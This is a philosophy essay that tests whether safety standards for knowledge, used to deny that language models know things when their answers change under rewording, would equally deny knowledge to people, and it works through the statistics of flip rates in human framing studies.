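# Human framing and question-wording effects as a test of safety standards for AI knowledge

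## Safe belief and the case against knowledge in language models

Many epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, hold that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Philosophers and computer scientists have begun to apply the same standard to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text, and the models answer a question by predicting, piece by piece, how the text should continue. Their answers to factual questions are often right, but sometimes change when the question is reworded, which seems to be the kind of fragility the standard rules out. But people's answers also change with the wording and order of questions, and occasionally for no visible reason.

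A language model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives this pair as an illustration, not as output from a particular run. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a recorded case. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, correctly answered "Greek" to a question in its original wording, but answered "film" to one paraphrase and "English" to another.

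Did the model know the answer before anyone reworded the question? Its first answer was true, and because Yu and colleagues had switched off random sampling, it would have given that answer every time it received the same wording. The answer was therefore not a lucky guess in the ordinary sense. Yet the model no longer gave it after an equivalent rewording (a change in wording that leaves the question's correct answer the same).

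### The safety condition

Under the safety condition, a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false when formed in the same way. This sense of safety is unrelated to preventing harm. Ernest Sosa defended a version of the condition in 1999, Timothy Williamson in 2000 and Duncan Pritchard in 2005. It is one of several modal standards, which are conditions on knowledge that concern what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.

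A stopped clock shows why someone would want a safety condition on knowledge. In the version that Vandenburgh (2023) retells in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, a clock has stopped at 8:14 and someone happens to glance at it at 8:14. Their belief about the time is true, and they had good reason for it because clocks are mostly right. A minute later, the same glance would have produced a false belief.

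The lottery is the harder case because the belief is overwhelmingly likely to be true. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) describes someone who holds a national lottery ticket and concludes from the odds alone that it is a losing ticket. Even if the ticket did lose, and even though this way of forming the belief would give the right result almost every time, the holder does not know that it lost, because the belief would have been false if a few coloured balls had fallen slightly differently. Reading the result in a respected newspaper does give knowledge, since such newspapers take great care to print the right numbers and could not easily print the wrong ones. Pritchard suggests that anyone who doubts that the difference matters imagine an acquaintance who tears up the ticket because of the odds alone, without checking the result.

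Probability cannot explain why someone who reads the lottery result in a newspaper knows that a ticket lost, while someone who goes by the odds does not. A newspaper may well misprint a result more often than once in ten million, and a ticket may have less than one chance in ten million of winning. The person who goes by the odds would then be right more often than the newspaper reader but would still lack the reader's knowledge, so a belief can be unsafe even when it is very probably true.

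Applying the condition means holding the basis fixed. A basis is the way a belief came about, such as reading the paper or working from the odds. The newspaper reader could easily have skipped the paper and gone by the odds, but that possibility doesn't count against the reader's actual belief, because it involves a different basis. It is harder to decide how narrowly to describe a basis. If the model's basis for answering "Berlin" is "responding to that exact string of words", no rewording can count against the belief, because every new wording brings a new basis, and with sampling off the model would have given the same answer to the original wording. If the basis is "answering questions from what it learned in training", the model's mistakes about football count against its belief about Berlin, which seems just as wrong. The case against model knowledge depends on a description between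 these two: the model's way of answering what Germany's capital is, however the question is worded. That description is reasonable, since a person who remembers that Berlin is the capital presumably uses the same memory however a quizmaster phrases the question, and few people would say that a new sentence makes a new basis.

A possibility is nearby when little would have had to be different for it to come about. Philosophers model this with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone, and a measure of how far each differs from the actual one. A belief is safe if, in every world *w′* with d(*w*, *w′*) < ε where the subject forms a belief about the same question on the same basis, that belief is true. Here *w* is the actual world, d(*w*, *w′*) is the distance from it to *w′*, and ε is the cut-off beyond which a difference is too great to matter. (Stricter and looser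 versions disagree about whether every such belief must be true, or only nearly all.) Vandenburgh's wording covers only the worlds in which the subject holds the very same belief. That test is too easy for a question like the capital of Germany. Berlin is the capital in all the nearby worlds, so the belief that it is Berlin would be true in all of them, however the model arrived at it. The danger is that the same basis would have produced Hamburg, so the condition has to cover that answer if it is to be a useful test of beliefs about settled facts.

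Counting differences in the data does not measure the distance between two situations, as Vandenburgh argues using a system that diagnoses Covid from chest x-rays. If the patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel might have changed, although intuitively the situation would be almost the same. Conversely, if a hacker replaced a healthy patient's x-ray with a perfect copy of a sick patient's, the system would receive the same image as it would for the sick patient, but in a very different situation. The same applies to questions. "What is the capital of Iran?" and "What is the capital of Iraq?" differ by one letter and have different answers, while two requests for the capital of Germany may have few words in common even though the same person is equally likely to use either on a given occasion.

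Nearness also depends on surroundings. Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. Its correct diagnoses are safe where SARS is rare, but not in a hospital with many SARS patients, because the detector could easily have been testing one of them instead. The case follows Alvin Goldman's earlier example of a driver who looks at a real barn in a district full of convincing barn façades and so does not know that it is a barn. For language models, the range of wordings that users actually type plays the role of the district.

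### Pritchard's argument that generative AI is reliable but unsafe

In the philosophy journal *Synthese* in August 2026, Pritchard applied the safety condition to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. He grants that such systems are reliable, meaning that they give accurate results with high probability, but he claims that they are unsafe and that trusting them therefore does not lead to knowledge.

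Pritchard's argument starts from trust, which involves at least reliance. He holds that relying on a person or device is appropriate only when the outcome could not easily fail. He imagines a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He thinks nobody should trust this parachute, even though it is statistically reliable. On his account, skydivers carry a reserve for the same reason. The main parachute does not fail often, but the reserve means that they could not easily end up without a working one.

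As in the lottery case, a true belief from a reliable process can fall short of knowledge because it could easily have been false. So someone who believes something only on the word of a source that could easily be wrong does not know it, even if the source is seldom wrong and the belief is true.

Pritchard gives two kinds of evidence that generative AI is a source of this kind. The first is that the systems invent facts, and publications to support them, as confidently as they state true ones. They also tend to withdraw a false statement as soon as a user objects, which Pritchard reads as indifference to truth, unlike a human expert's honest mistake or a liar's deceit. The second is that the systems are sensitive to tiny changes in images. A system may describe one picture accurately and get another completely wrong, even when no human eye could tell the two apart.

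Fabrications show that errors happen and are hard to spot, but they are weaker evidence that any given correct answer came close to being wrong. Suppose a system invents one legal citation in fifty but is completely reliable on European capitals. A user who asks it for the capital of Germany is then rather like the newspaper reader. Pritchard could reply that the invented citations do count, because the user cannot tell the reliable topics from the others and bases the belief on trust in the system generally. That may be right, but the result then depends on how broadly one describes the basis of a belief, which the lottery example does not settle.

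The image evidence has other weaknesses. Pritchard cites 2019 work by Su and colleagues. As Vandenburgh describes it, their method altered a single pixel to change the verdict of a classifier, a program that picks a label for a picture. That task is quite different from a chatbot describing a photograph. Someone also had to search for the pixel. Vandenburgh holds that such possibilities undermine knowledge only where an attack is likely enough, and most people's photographs are not attacked.

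Pritchard's conclusion is narrower than his paper's title suggests. It concerns what users can come to know by trusting a system's output alone. Someone who also checks the output against independent evidence, as Pritchard recommends, may well gain knowledge. The conclusion covers current generative AI, and he leaves open whether later kinds of AI might meet the standard, though he doubts that agentic AI will, since its promoters usually describe it as an extension of generative AI. His evidence does not include the effects of rewording prompts. He also thinks that models hold no beliefs, so he does not claim that their beliefs are unsafe. He argues that a trustworthy informant must present what it believes to be true, and that a generative system cannot believe its output to be true or false because it does not understand the language it produces. In this respect he compares it to a thermometer.

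### From what users know to what a model knows

The argument so far concerns what users can learn from a language model, and it does not settle whether the model itself knows anything. A source may lack knowledge that its users can gain from it, as in Jennifer Lackey's example of the creationist schoolteacher, which Pritchard uses for a different purpose. The teacher gives excellent lessons on evolution but believes none of it. On most accounts, she therefore cannot know what she teaches, yet Lackey argues that her pupils can gain knowledge from her lessons.

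Pritchard's conclusion applies to the model only if the model has a belief, or some state enough like a belief, that could be safe or unsafe. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine the neighbouring idea that models have credences, meaning degrees of confidence in propositions. They find it at least plausible that such states exist, but consider the current evidence inconclusive. They also warn that, even if the states exist, the techniques researchers use to measure them may not track the truth about them. This is thin support for saying that models believe things, but it is enough to grant the supposition for the sake of argument, as the comparison with people does from here on. On this supposition, a model that answers "Berlin" has a belief-like state with Berlin as its content. If models have no beliefs or belief-like states,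 they have no knowledge, and experiments with wording are irrelevant to the question.

Showing that a belief is unsafe also requires wrong answers to the same question on the same basis. If a model answers "Berlin" to a question, then answering "Hamburg" to an equivalent rewording is much better evidence of how firmly it holds the first answer than an invented citation in an essay on tax law.

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) comes closer to the question of what a model itself knows by applying Pritchard's earlier work on luck to the model's successes. When a model acts correctly but explains the action wrongly, the paper classes the success as lucky and denies that it amounts to knowledge. But a bad explanation does not show that the action could easily have gone wrong. Many people, for example, reliably recognise a friend's face but explain badly how they do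 it.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes closer to the flawed parachute. The researchers collected 995 questions that one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, answered correctly in 30 tries out of 30, which would pass any ordinary test of reliability. When they added misleading material to the prompt, accuracy on the same questions fell to 33.8 per cent. In their example, the model consistently named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other AI agents in the conversation favoured that name.

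The fall is large, but it is not a clear case of unsafe belief. When a person gives way after several colleagues insist on another name, this does not obviously show that the first belief was fragile, because the second answer rests partly on what the colleagues said and so has a different basis. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report two errors that arose from added context or a change of language. A model that had correctly placed the municipality of Acolman in Mexico moved it to Pakistan, and the network given for the television series *Zoey 101* changed from Nickelodeon to MTV. Translating a question does not change its correct answer, so an error that follows a change of language is closer to the kind of case the argument requires. However, the researchers picked these cases after seeing the errors, so the cases show that such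 errors happen but not how often.

### The parity argument

With these additions, the case against the model starts from the premise that knowledge requires safety. Some of a model's correct answers would have been wrong, on the same basis, if the question had been given an equivalent rewording, and a rewording is about as close as a possibility can be. So the model did not know those answers. The parity argument is that a standard that denies models knowledge because their answers flip must also deny it to people whose answers flip as much.

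Vandenburgh argued early on that safety cannot require AI systems to withstand every small, deliberate manipulation of their input, as some computer scientists want, because human judgement does not withstand it either. A convincing liar can fool a good listener, and a zookeeper could paint a mule to look like a zebra. People still gain knowledge from testimony and eyesight, because such tricks are remote possibilities in normal circumstances. This argument works for deliberate tricks but helps much less with rewording, because a question can be worded differently without anyone intending to deceive. If ordinary changes of wording flip people's answers, those flips are nearby possibilities.

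The argument in full has four premises:

1. A subject knows the answer to a question only if the same basis would not easily have produced a wrong answer, and equivalent rewordings are among the nearby cases.
2. For many questions that models answer correctly, an equivalent rewording would have produced a wrong answer.
3. For many questions that people answer correctly, a comparable change would have produced a wrong answer, and about as often.
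4. People know many things, including many of the answers that premise 3 describes.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that models lack knowledge on the questions concerned. Premises 1 and 3 imply the same about people, which contradicts premise 4. The argument fails without the second half of premise 4. If people's answers flipped only on things they half remembered, we could easily concede that they had never known those things, and keep premise 1.

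Premise 2 has some support already. Yu and colleagues found that after a single paraphrase, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, got wrong between 4.5 and 9.9 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, depending on the question set and on which of two programs wrote the paraphrase. With five paraphrases of each question, it got between 12 and 26 per cent of them wrong at least once. These figures may not reflect ordinary use, because the researchers had trained the programs to produce paraphrases that cause errors, and the instructions suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language, which few users write. But *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) reports that two much smaller models lost 6 to 10 points of accuracy on paraphrases that were not designed to cause errors.

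Even taken at face value, the GPT-5 figures do not undermine most of the model's correct answers. Premises 1 and 2 therefore support a verdict only question by question, that the model does not know some of what it gets right, rather than the general claim that models know nothing. There is independent reason to expect a model's correct answers to differ in how stable they are. Shi and colleagues measured how much a model's internal representation of a fact changes when the question is asked differently, then looked at questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. Under new conditions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly 83.8 per cent of the time for facts with stable representations and 66.3 per cent of the time for facts with unstable ones.

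Premise 3 most needs evidence. Much of the best-known research on wording concerns opinions, which have no correct answers, so it does not show whether rewording a question makes people get it wrong. "Comparable" is also a hard standard to meet when one side of the comparison is software reading a paraphrase and the other is a person talking to an interviewer by telephone.

Even if all four premises look plausible, we must either reject one or explain why people and models fall under different rules, and there are three ways to do this.

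The first option is to reject the standard, either by giving up the safety condition or by weakening it so that ordinary rewordings no longer defeat knowledge. Changes in a model's answers when a question is reworded would then not be enough to show that it lacks knowledge. Anyone who takes this option needs another explanation of why the lottery ticket-holder and the person reading a stopped clock lack knowledge.

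The second option is to keep the standard and accept scepticism about people, at least for the facts on which their answers would flip. This is consistent, but it implies that a great many people do not know things they would happily bet money on, which seems a lot to accept for the sake of an argument about chatbots.

The third is to find a relevant difference between models and people, which is probably what most people who want to deny knowledge to models will try. The difference could be one of size. If models' answers flip far more than people's do under the same changes, premise 3 is false. The difference could also be one of kind, and the indifference to truth that Pritchard sees in models is a candidate. But a difference of kind changes the argument. If a model's answers are no more fragile than a person's, and the model lacks knowledge because it is indifferent to truth, then the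 flips are irrelevant to whether it has knowledge.

Philosophers have not agreed on a solution. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and most of the rest computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54 per cent said that language models do not currently know things and 11 per cent said that they do. When asked whether knowledge should be defined differently for humans and non-humans, 33 per cent of the philosophers said yes and 30 per cent wanted the same definition, so the parity argument's premise that one standard should apply to everybody lacks majority support among them. The survey also asked about five definitions of knowledge, but none was based on safety, so we can't tell how many of the doubters had safety in mind. The definition most popular with philosophers, which 62 per cent agreed with, ties knowledge to intellectual virtue, or roughly to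 belief that comes from aiming at the truth. Someone who accepts that definition and thinks that models don't aim at the truth can deny that they have knowledge without appealing to safety.

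## Measuring how often an answer would have changed

The parity argument needs evidence that individual people who answered a question correctly would have got it wrong if asked differently. Much research has examined framing effects, in which people answer differently because the same facts or options are described differently, but most of it cannot directly provide that evidence.

In the usual experiment, which has a between-subject design, researchers split people at random into two groups, give each group one version of a question and compare the results. If 90 per cent of one group and only 80 per cent of the other answer correctly, and the groups are large, the wording almost certainly made a difference. But nobody answered both versions, so the researchers never saw anyone change an answer. The results imply only that at least 10 per cent of people would have changed theirs if they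 had been given the other version.

### The bounds on the flip rate

Suppose a quiz question has a plain wording and a convoluted one, and that each person has a definite answer that they would give to each. Everyone then belongs in one of four cells, where the letters stand for shares of all the people:

| | Right on the convoluted wording | Wrong on the convoluted wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on the plain wording** | *a* | *b* |
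| **Wrong on the plain wording** | *c* | *d* |

The experiment measures the share of people who are right on the plain wording, *p* = *a* + *b*, and the share who are right on the convoluted wording, *q* = *a* + *c*. Here *a* is the share who would get both wordings right, *b* the share who would get only the plain one right, and *c* the share who would get only the convoluted one right. The flip rate, the share of answers that differ between the two versions, is *b* + *c* = *p* + *q* − 2*a*. This depends on *a*, which a between-subject experiment does not measure.

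It does limit *a*, however. The share who get both right can't be larger than the share who get either one right, so *a* is at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. That gives the lowest possible flip rate, |*p* − *q*|. And if *p* and *q* add up to more than 1, some people must be right on both, so *a* is at least *p* + *q* − 1, which gives a highest possible flip rate of 2 − *p* − *q*. If *p* and *q* add up to less than 1, *a* can be zero and the highest flip rate is *p* + *q*. Altogether:

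|*p* − *q*| ≤ flip rate ≤ the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*

(This counts only changes between right and wrong. If people can also swap one wrong answer for another, the upper limit rises to 100 per cent when *p* + *q* is below 1, and otherwise stays the same.)

If 90 per cent of people get the plain wording right and 80 per cent get the convoluted one right, the flip rate is between 10 and 30 per cent. It is 10 per cent if everyone who gets the convoluted wording right would also get the plain one right. It is 30 per cent if nobody would get both wrong, because the 20 per cent who get the convoluted wording wrong and the 10 per cent who get the plain one wrong would then be different people. The top of the range is unrealistic for most questions, since people who know the answer tend to be right both times. If being right on one wording had no connection with being right on the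 other, the flip rate would be 26 per cent (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), and any tendency for the same people to be right on both would lower it.

For the safety condition, though, the flip rate counts too much. It includes people who got the plain wording wrong and would have got the convoluted one right, and they had no true belief to lose. The right-to-wrong rate, which is the share of correct answers that would have been wrong under the other version, matters more. From the plain wording to the convoluted one, this rate is *b* divided by *p*, where *b* is at least *p* − *q* (or zero, if *q* is larger) and at most the smaller of *p* and 1 − *q*. In the example, between 10 and 20 of the 90 people who got the plain wording right would have got the convoluted one wrong, or about 11 to 22 per cent. In the other direction, between 0 and 10 of the 80 people who got the convoluted wording right would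 have got the plain one wrong, or 0 to 12.5 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies when an experiment finds no framing effect. If half of each group answers correctly, the flip rate could be zero, or even 100 per cent if everyone changes their answer and the changes cancel out.

### Changes that happen anyway

In a within-subject design, each person answers both versions of a question, and researchers count how often the two answers differ. Someone whose answers differ might also have answered differently if asked the same version twice, so researchers need a repeat baseline, which is how often answers change when the wording stays the same.

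People often change their answers to moral questions even when the wording stays almost the same, so the baseline is high. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma someone could save five people by sacrificing one, and participants rated on a seven-point scale whether that person should do it. The researchers changed only the characters' names, to make participants less likely to remember the stories. Between the two sessions, 49 per cent of the ratings changed. Fourteen per cent of all ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, reversing the verdict, and roughly another 11 per cent moved onto or off the midpoint. The reversal rate ranged from 8 to 20 per cent across the dilemmas.

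Most of these changes do not seem to come from people having good reasons to change their minds. In a third round about a week later, 12 per cent of ratings reversed again, and people who had already reversed a judgment were more likely to do so again, which we would not expect if they had thought the matter through and settled on a better view. Only 16 per cent of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them. Some of the reversals may just be carelessness, although the researchers had excluded everyone who failed an attention check.

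Subtracting the repeat baseline from the flip rate can make the effect of the wording look much too small. Suppose a person has a probability *x* of answering the plain wording correctly each time and *y* of answering the convoluted one correctly, and that one answer doesn't influence the next. If they answer the plain wording twice, the chance of a flip is 2*x*(1 − *x*). If they answer the convoluted wording twice, it is 2*y*(1 − *y*). If they answer each once, it is *x*(1 − *y*) + *y*(1 − *x*). Subtracting the average of the two repeat baselines from the flip rate across wordings leaves (*x* − *y*)², which is the square of the difference in accuracy rather than the difference itself.

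Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time on the plain wording and 70 per cent of the time on the convoluted one would flip 34 per cent of the time across wordings, against an average baseline of 30 per cent. So a 20-point loss in accuracy adds only 4 points to the flip rate. The right-to-wrong rate reflects the full loss better, because after a correct answer to the plain wording, the same person would be wrong 10 per cent of the time on a repeat and 30 per cent of the time on the convoluted wording.

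If a person could easily have given a wrong answer to the identical question, that seems to count against the belief at least as much as a wrong answer to a rewording does. The repeat baseline therefore matters in itself, and it also lets researchers separate the flips that wording causes from those that would have happened anyway. Yu and colleagues tested models with random sampling switched off, which made the baseline zero by design, so they could attribute every flip to the paraphrase, but researchers cannot switch off the equivalent in people.

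### Sinnott-Armstrong and Demaree-Cotton on moral intuitions

Philosophers have already disputed how many moral beliefs framing would change. In 2008 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher at Duke University, used framing effects to attack moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any inference from other beliefs. He argued that intuitions subject to framing effects are unreliable, that these effects occur in many circumstances, and that we ought to know this. He concluded that our moral intuitions in those circumstances are not justified without independent confirmation, and so need support from argument.

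This argument is about justification and reliability, while the parity argument is about knowledge and safety, but both rely on the same kind of evidence. It also doesn't require us to know which answers are correct. If someone thinks it wrong to divert a runaway trolley when told that this would kill one person, but would have thought it right if told that it would save five, one of those judgments must be mistaken, even if nobody can say which.

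Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, grants that unreliable intuitions need confirmation, but replies that Sinnott-Armstrong never shows how likely framing is to change them. Few philosophers demand perfect reliability, since eyesight would fail that test too. So framing makes intuitions unreliable only if it is sufficiently likely to determine them, not just because it sometimes affects them. On her definition, a frame determines a person's belief if changing only the frame would have led the person to a belief inconsistent with the actual one. This is close to the safety condition, applied only to changes of frame.

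She then estimates how often that happens by taking the difference between the two groups in each study. Her main illustration is a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron. Participants read about Nick, who sells a car to Kathy and lies to her about a defect. Kathy is a stranger in one version, an acquaintance in another and a friend in a third. Half the participants read the stranger version first and the friend version last, and the other half read them in the opposite order. After each version, they rated how immoral Nick's behaviour was. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88 per cent rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66 per cent of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton concludes that there was a 22 per cent chance that the order determined a participant's judgment.

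Demaree-Cotton does the same for the other studies she found, most of which tested order effects, including some on professional philosophers. Across the 30 statistically significant results, framing left between 60 and 96 per cent of judgments unaffected, with an average of 80 per cent. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is not justified if the believer should assign it a 45 per cent probability of error. Demaree-Cotton thinks 80 per cent is probably good enough for initial justification, which later evidence could still overturn, though she admits her intuitions about the cut-off are not very strong.

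But the difference between the groups is the lowest flip rate that fits the results, so her 80 per cent is a maximum. Her method gives the actual flip rate only if nobody flips against the trend. She assumes this in an aside, saying that people who gave the answer their frame discouraged would also have given it under the other frame. Exceptions are easy to imagine. Someone who reads about the stranger first might settle on a rating and repeat it for the friend to be consistent, but might have rated them differently in the other order.

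Without the assumption, Haidt and Baron's results fit any flip rate from 22 to 46 per cent. In the extreme case, the 34 per cent who did not rate lying to the friend as worse in the friend-first order would all have done so in the stranger-first order, and the 12 per cent who did not do so in the stranger-first order would all have done so in the friend-first order. Applying the bounds to other results that Demaree-Cotton lists gives even wider ranges:

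| Judgment | Agreement in the two orders | Unaffected, by Demaree-Cotton's method | Flip rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | 88% and 66% | 78% | 22% to 46% |
| Causing harm by an act is worse than by an omission | 80% and 50% | 70% | 30% to 70% |
| A morally lucky act and an unlucky one are equally good or bad | 62% and 66% | 96% | 4% to 72% |
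| It is acceptable to push a man in front of a trolley to save five | 46% and 48% | No significant effect | 2% to 94% |

On these numbers alone, the true figure behind the highest value in Demaree-Cotton's table, 96 per cent, could be as low as 28 per cent, though she calls 96 per cent surely reliable enough. She also suggests treating results with no significant effect as approaching 100 per cent unaffected, but agreement of 46 and 48 per cent would be possible even if almost everyone changed their mind. These extremes are very unlikely. If people's judgments in one order were unrelated to their judgments in the other, the flip rate for lying to a friend would be 38 per cent, and the actual rate is presumably lower. So her estimate for that case may be off by several points, but not by 24.

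In the retest study, 14 per cent of judgments reversed when the same question was asked twice, although repeating a question creates no trend. This gives some reason to expect flips against the trend. Demaree-Cotton could fairly reply that no frame determined those reversals. If so, her figures may be reasonable estimates of how many judgments the frame changed, but not of how many would have come out differently, which is what matters for the safety condition.

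Averaging over everyone also hides differences in risk, even if nobody flips against the trend. In the stranger-first order, 88 of every 100 people rated lying to the friend as worse, and 22 of those 88, or 25 per cent, would have changed their judgment. In the friend-first order, 34 of every 100 did not rate it as worse, and 22 of those 34, or 65 per cent, would have changed theirs, well above Sinnott-Armstrong's cut-off of 45 per cent. Demaree-Cotton knows that the risk varies in this way, but defends the average because people rarely know which frame they are facing or which way it is shifting their judgment. The average is a sensible way to assess moral judgment in general, but the safety condition applies to particular beliefs, and some of these would have changed much more easily than the average suggests.

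Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that someone can be consistently wrong, so 80 per cent consistency does not mean 80 per cent reliability. If exactly 20 per cent of judgments flip between two frames, each of those judgments is wrong in one of the frames, and the other 80 per cent could all be right or all be wrong. Average accuracy across the two frames could therefore be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent.

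Demaree-Cotton also argues that her figures exaggerate the problem for everyday morality, because the experiments mostly use strange dilemmas on which people have weak opinions. This is plausible, since framing effects outside morality tend to shrink when people hold strong attitudes. However, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's retest results don't suggest that opinions on dilemmas are unusually weak. Ratings a week apart had a correlation of 0.66, about the same as for other measures of moral judgment. But the retest measured response instability (changes in a person's answer to an identical question), so people could still be less sensitive to framing on familiar questions.

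### What happens when people answer both versions

In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) argue that between-subject experiments alone cannot show how far framing affects moral judgments. They tested four types of moral framing effect on people who saw both framings, and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, which is a more modest claim than a case against moral intuitions in general.

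A larger experiment shows how much the measured rate of change depends on what counts as a change. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. They rated the two cases differently in 62 per cent of pairs, but the average gap was only about one point out of a possible five, so many of them may have reached the same verdict slightly more or less strongly. And when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed only the names, 49 per cent of ratings on their seven-point scale still changed. The studies differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but some of the 62 per cent is probably instability unrelated to the differences between the cases.

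Participants in the 2026 experiment also judged the cases a second time. Among those who again saw them one at a time, 38 per cent of the inconsistencies disappeared, compared with 51 or 52 per cent among those who saw the two cases side by side. This suggests that within-subject designs can miss flips that would have happened if people had seen only one version, because people who notice that two questions are equivalent may make their answers match. Leaving a week between versions makes this less likely but gives people more time to change their minds for other reasons.

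Within-subject designs also show whether a few people produce most of the changes. Demaree-Cotton had wondered whether her 20 per cent meant that everyone is vulnerable a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of people are always vulnerable. Over the first week of the retest study, 46 per cent of participants reversed none of their six judgments, 33 per cent reversed one, 16 per cent reversed two and about 5 per cent reversed more. Instability was fairly widespread, but this doesn't show whether vulnerability to framing is too. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that moral judgments could reverse between equivalent ways of asking for them, and that people who put more faith in intuition were more susceptible.

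Within-subject studies remain rare. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, and only 19 of the articles used within-subject designs. Valence framing means describing the same outcomes as gains or losses, such as lives saved or lives lost. In the best-known example, from 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered people a choice between programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 lives. When told that one programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble, but only 22 per cent did when told that 400 would die. These results imply that at least half of the participants, and perhaps as many as 94 per cent, would have changed their choice if they had read the other description.

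McDonald and colleagues measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between average answers divided by a measure of how widely the answers vary. They found an average *d* of 0.50 in between-subject experiments, usually considered a medium-sized effect, and 0.67 in within-subject ones. They warn against concluding that framing matters more when people see both versions, because the within-subject figure is calculated using the variation in how much each person's answers changed instead of the variation in the answers.

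They also found signs of publication bias. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing, and suspiciously many results had only just reached statistical significance. When they added estimates of the missing results, the between-subject effect fell to 0.22. If attitudes follow a bell curve and opinion is evenly split overall, a *d* of 0.50 would correspond to agreement of roughly 60 and 40 per cent under the two frames. A *d* of 0.22 would correspond to roughly 54 and 46 per cent. The minimum flip rates would be about 20 and 9 per cent, and the maximum would be 100 per cent in both cases.

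McDonald and colleagues rightly object that a difference between groups is not the probability that a frame determined a random person's judgment. It is harder to accept their claim that their evidence makes moral intuitions look less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, because their corrected effect implies a smaller gap between groups than the 20 points she found on average. The two reviews also barely overlap, because hers covers order effects and changes in who performs the action, while theirs covers gains and losses.

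### Changes in strength and changes in basis

A frame can also affect a judgment without reversing it. Andow argues that this matters even if Demaree-Cotton is right about how few verdicts change. In one study he discusses, the average rating for a trolley dilemma was either 3.24 or 2.12 on a six-point scale, depending on the order of the dilemmas. Both averages are on the same side of the midpoint, but the second is a much firmer judgment. The study had only 25 people in each group, so the exact figures are imprecise. Moral philosophers weigh conflicting intuitions against each other, so a frame that strengthens one intuition could change the theory a philosopher ends up with, even if it reverses none of them.

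For the safety condition, a change in the strength of a belief is less serious than a change in verdict, because someone less sure of a true belief still doesn't believe anything false. But weaker beliefs are easier to reverse, so a drop in confidence may mean that another rewording would have produced an error.

Some changes of verdict may also be less serious than they look, because the frame may have changed how the person formed the belief. Demaree-Cotton came to think that her earlier test had missed this when she responded to a book by Joshua May, who had argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, replied that his estimates were wrong and that framing would be a problem even if they were right. Demaree-Cotton, in *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*,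 objected instead that he had conceded too much to the sceptics. She imagines someone who is angry, becomes absorbed in a moral problem and reasons carefully to a conclusion. In a cheerful mood, the same person would have daydreamed and absent-mindedly reached the opposite one. She argues that the careful belief is justified even though it depended on an irrelevant mood.

The safety condition supports her view here, because careful reasoning is a different basis from daydreaming. But it is hard to check experimentally whether two answers had the same basis, and a supposed change of basis could be used to excuse any flip. If a rewording merely leads someone to recall a different fact or misread the question, it seems wrong to say that the basis has changed. That claim is much more plausible if the rewording leads them to work out an answer they would otherwise have recalled.

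### Questions with an answer key

The bounds and the repeat baseline apply to factual questions as well as moral ones, and they are more useful when there is an answer key, because researchers then know which bound to calculate. Nobody can say for certain whether lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger. If it is, at least 25 per cent of the correct judgments in Haidt and Baron's stranger-first group would have been wrong in the other order. If it isn't, at least 65 per cent of the correct judgments in the friend-first group would have been wrong in the other order.

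The bounds are also much tighter on easy questions. If 98 per cent of people are right on one wording and 97 per cent on another, the right-to-wrong rate from the first to the second is between 1 and 3 per cent. If those figures are 60 and 50 per cent, the rate could be anywhere from 17 to 83 per cent. The tighter bounds help in testing the parity argument, which depends on flips among things that people clearly know, because most of those are questions that nearly everyone gets right.

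Some correct answers to harder questions are guesses. Someone guessing among four options has a one in four chance of being right, and may well be wrong the next time. These flips raise the right-to-wrong rate, but they don't count against the safety condition, because a lucky guesser didn't know the answer. A high repeat baseline is one sign of guessing, though people who guess may also remember their first answer and repeat it. Answers of "don't know" also need separate treatment. Someone who would have said "don't know" to a reworded question would have lost a correct answer without gaining a false belief, so counting that answer as wrong overstates how unsafe the original belief was.

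The right-to-wrong rate is easier to measure directly in models than in people, because researchers can give the same model both wordings in separate conversations, so that it has no memory of its earlier answer. Yu and colleagues' figures for GPT-5 after a single paraphrase are rates of this kind, so they should be compared with human right-to-wrong rates. When a human experiment gives only the accuracy of two separate groups, the right-to-wrong rate is at least the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy.

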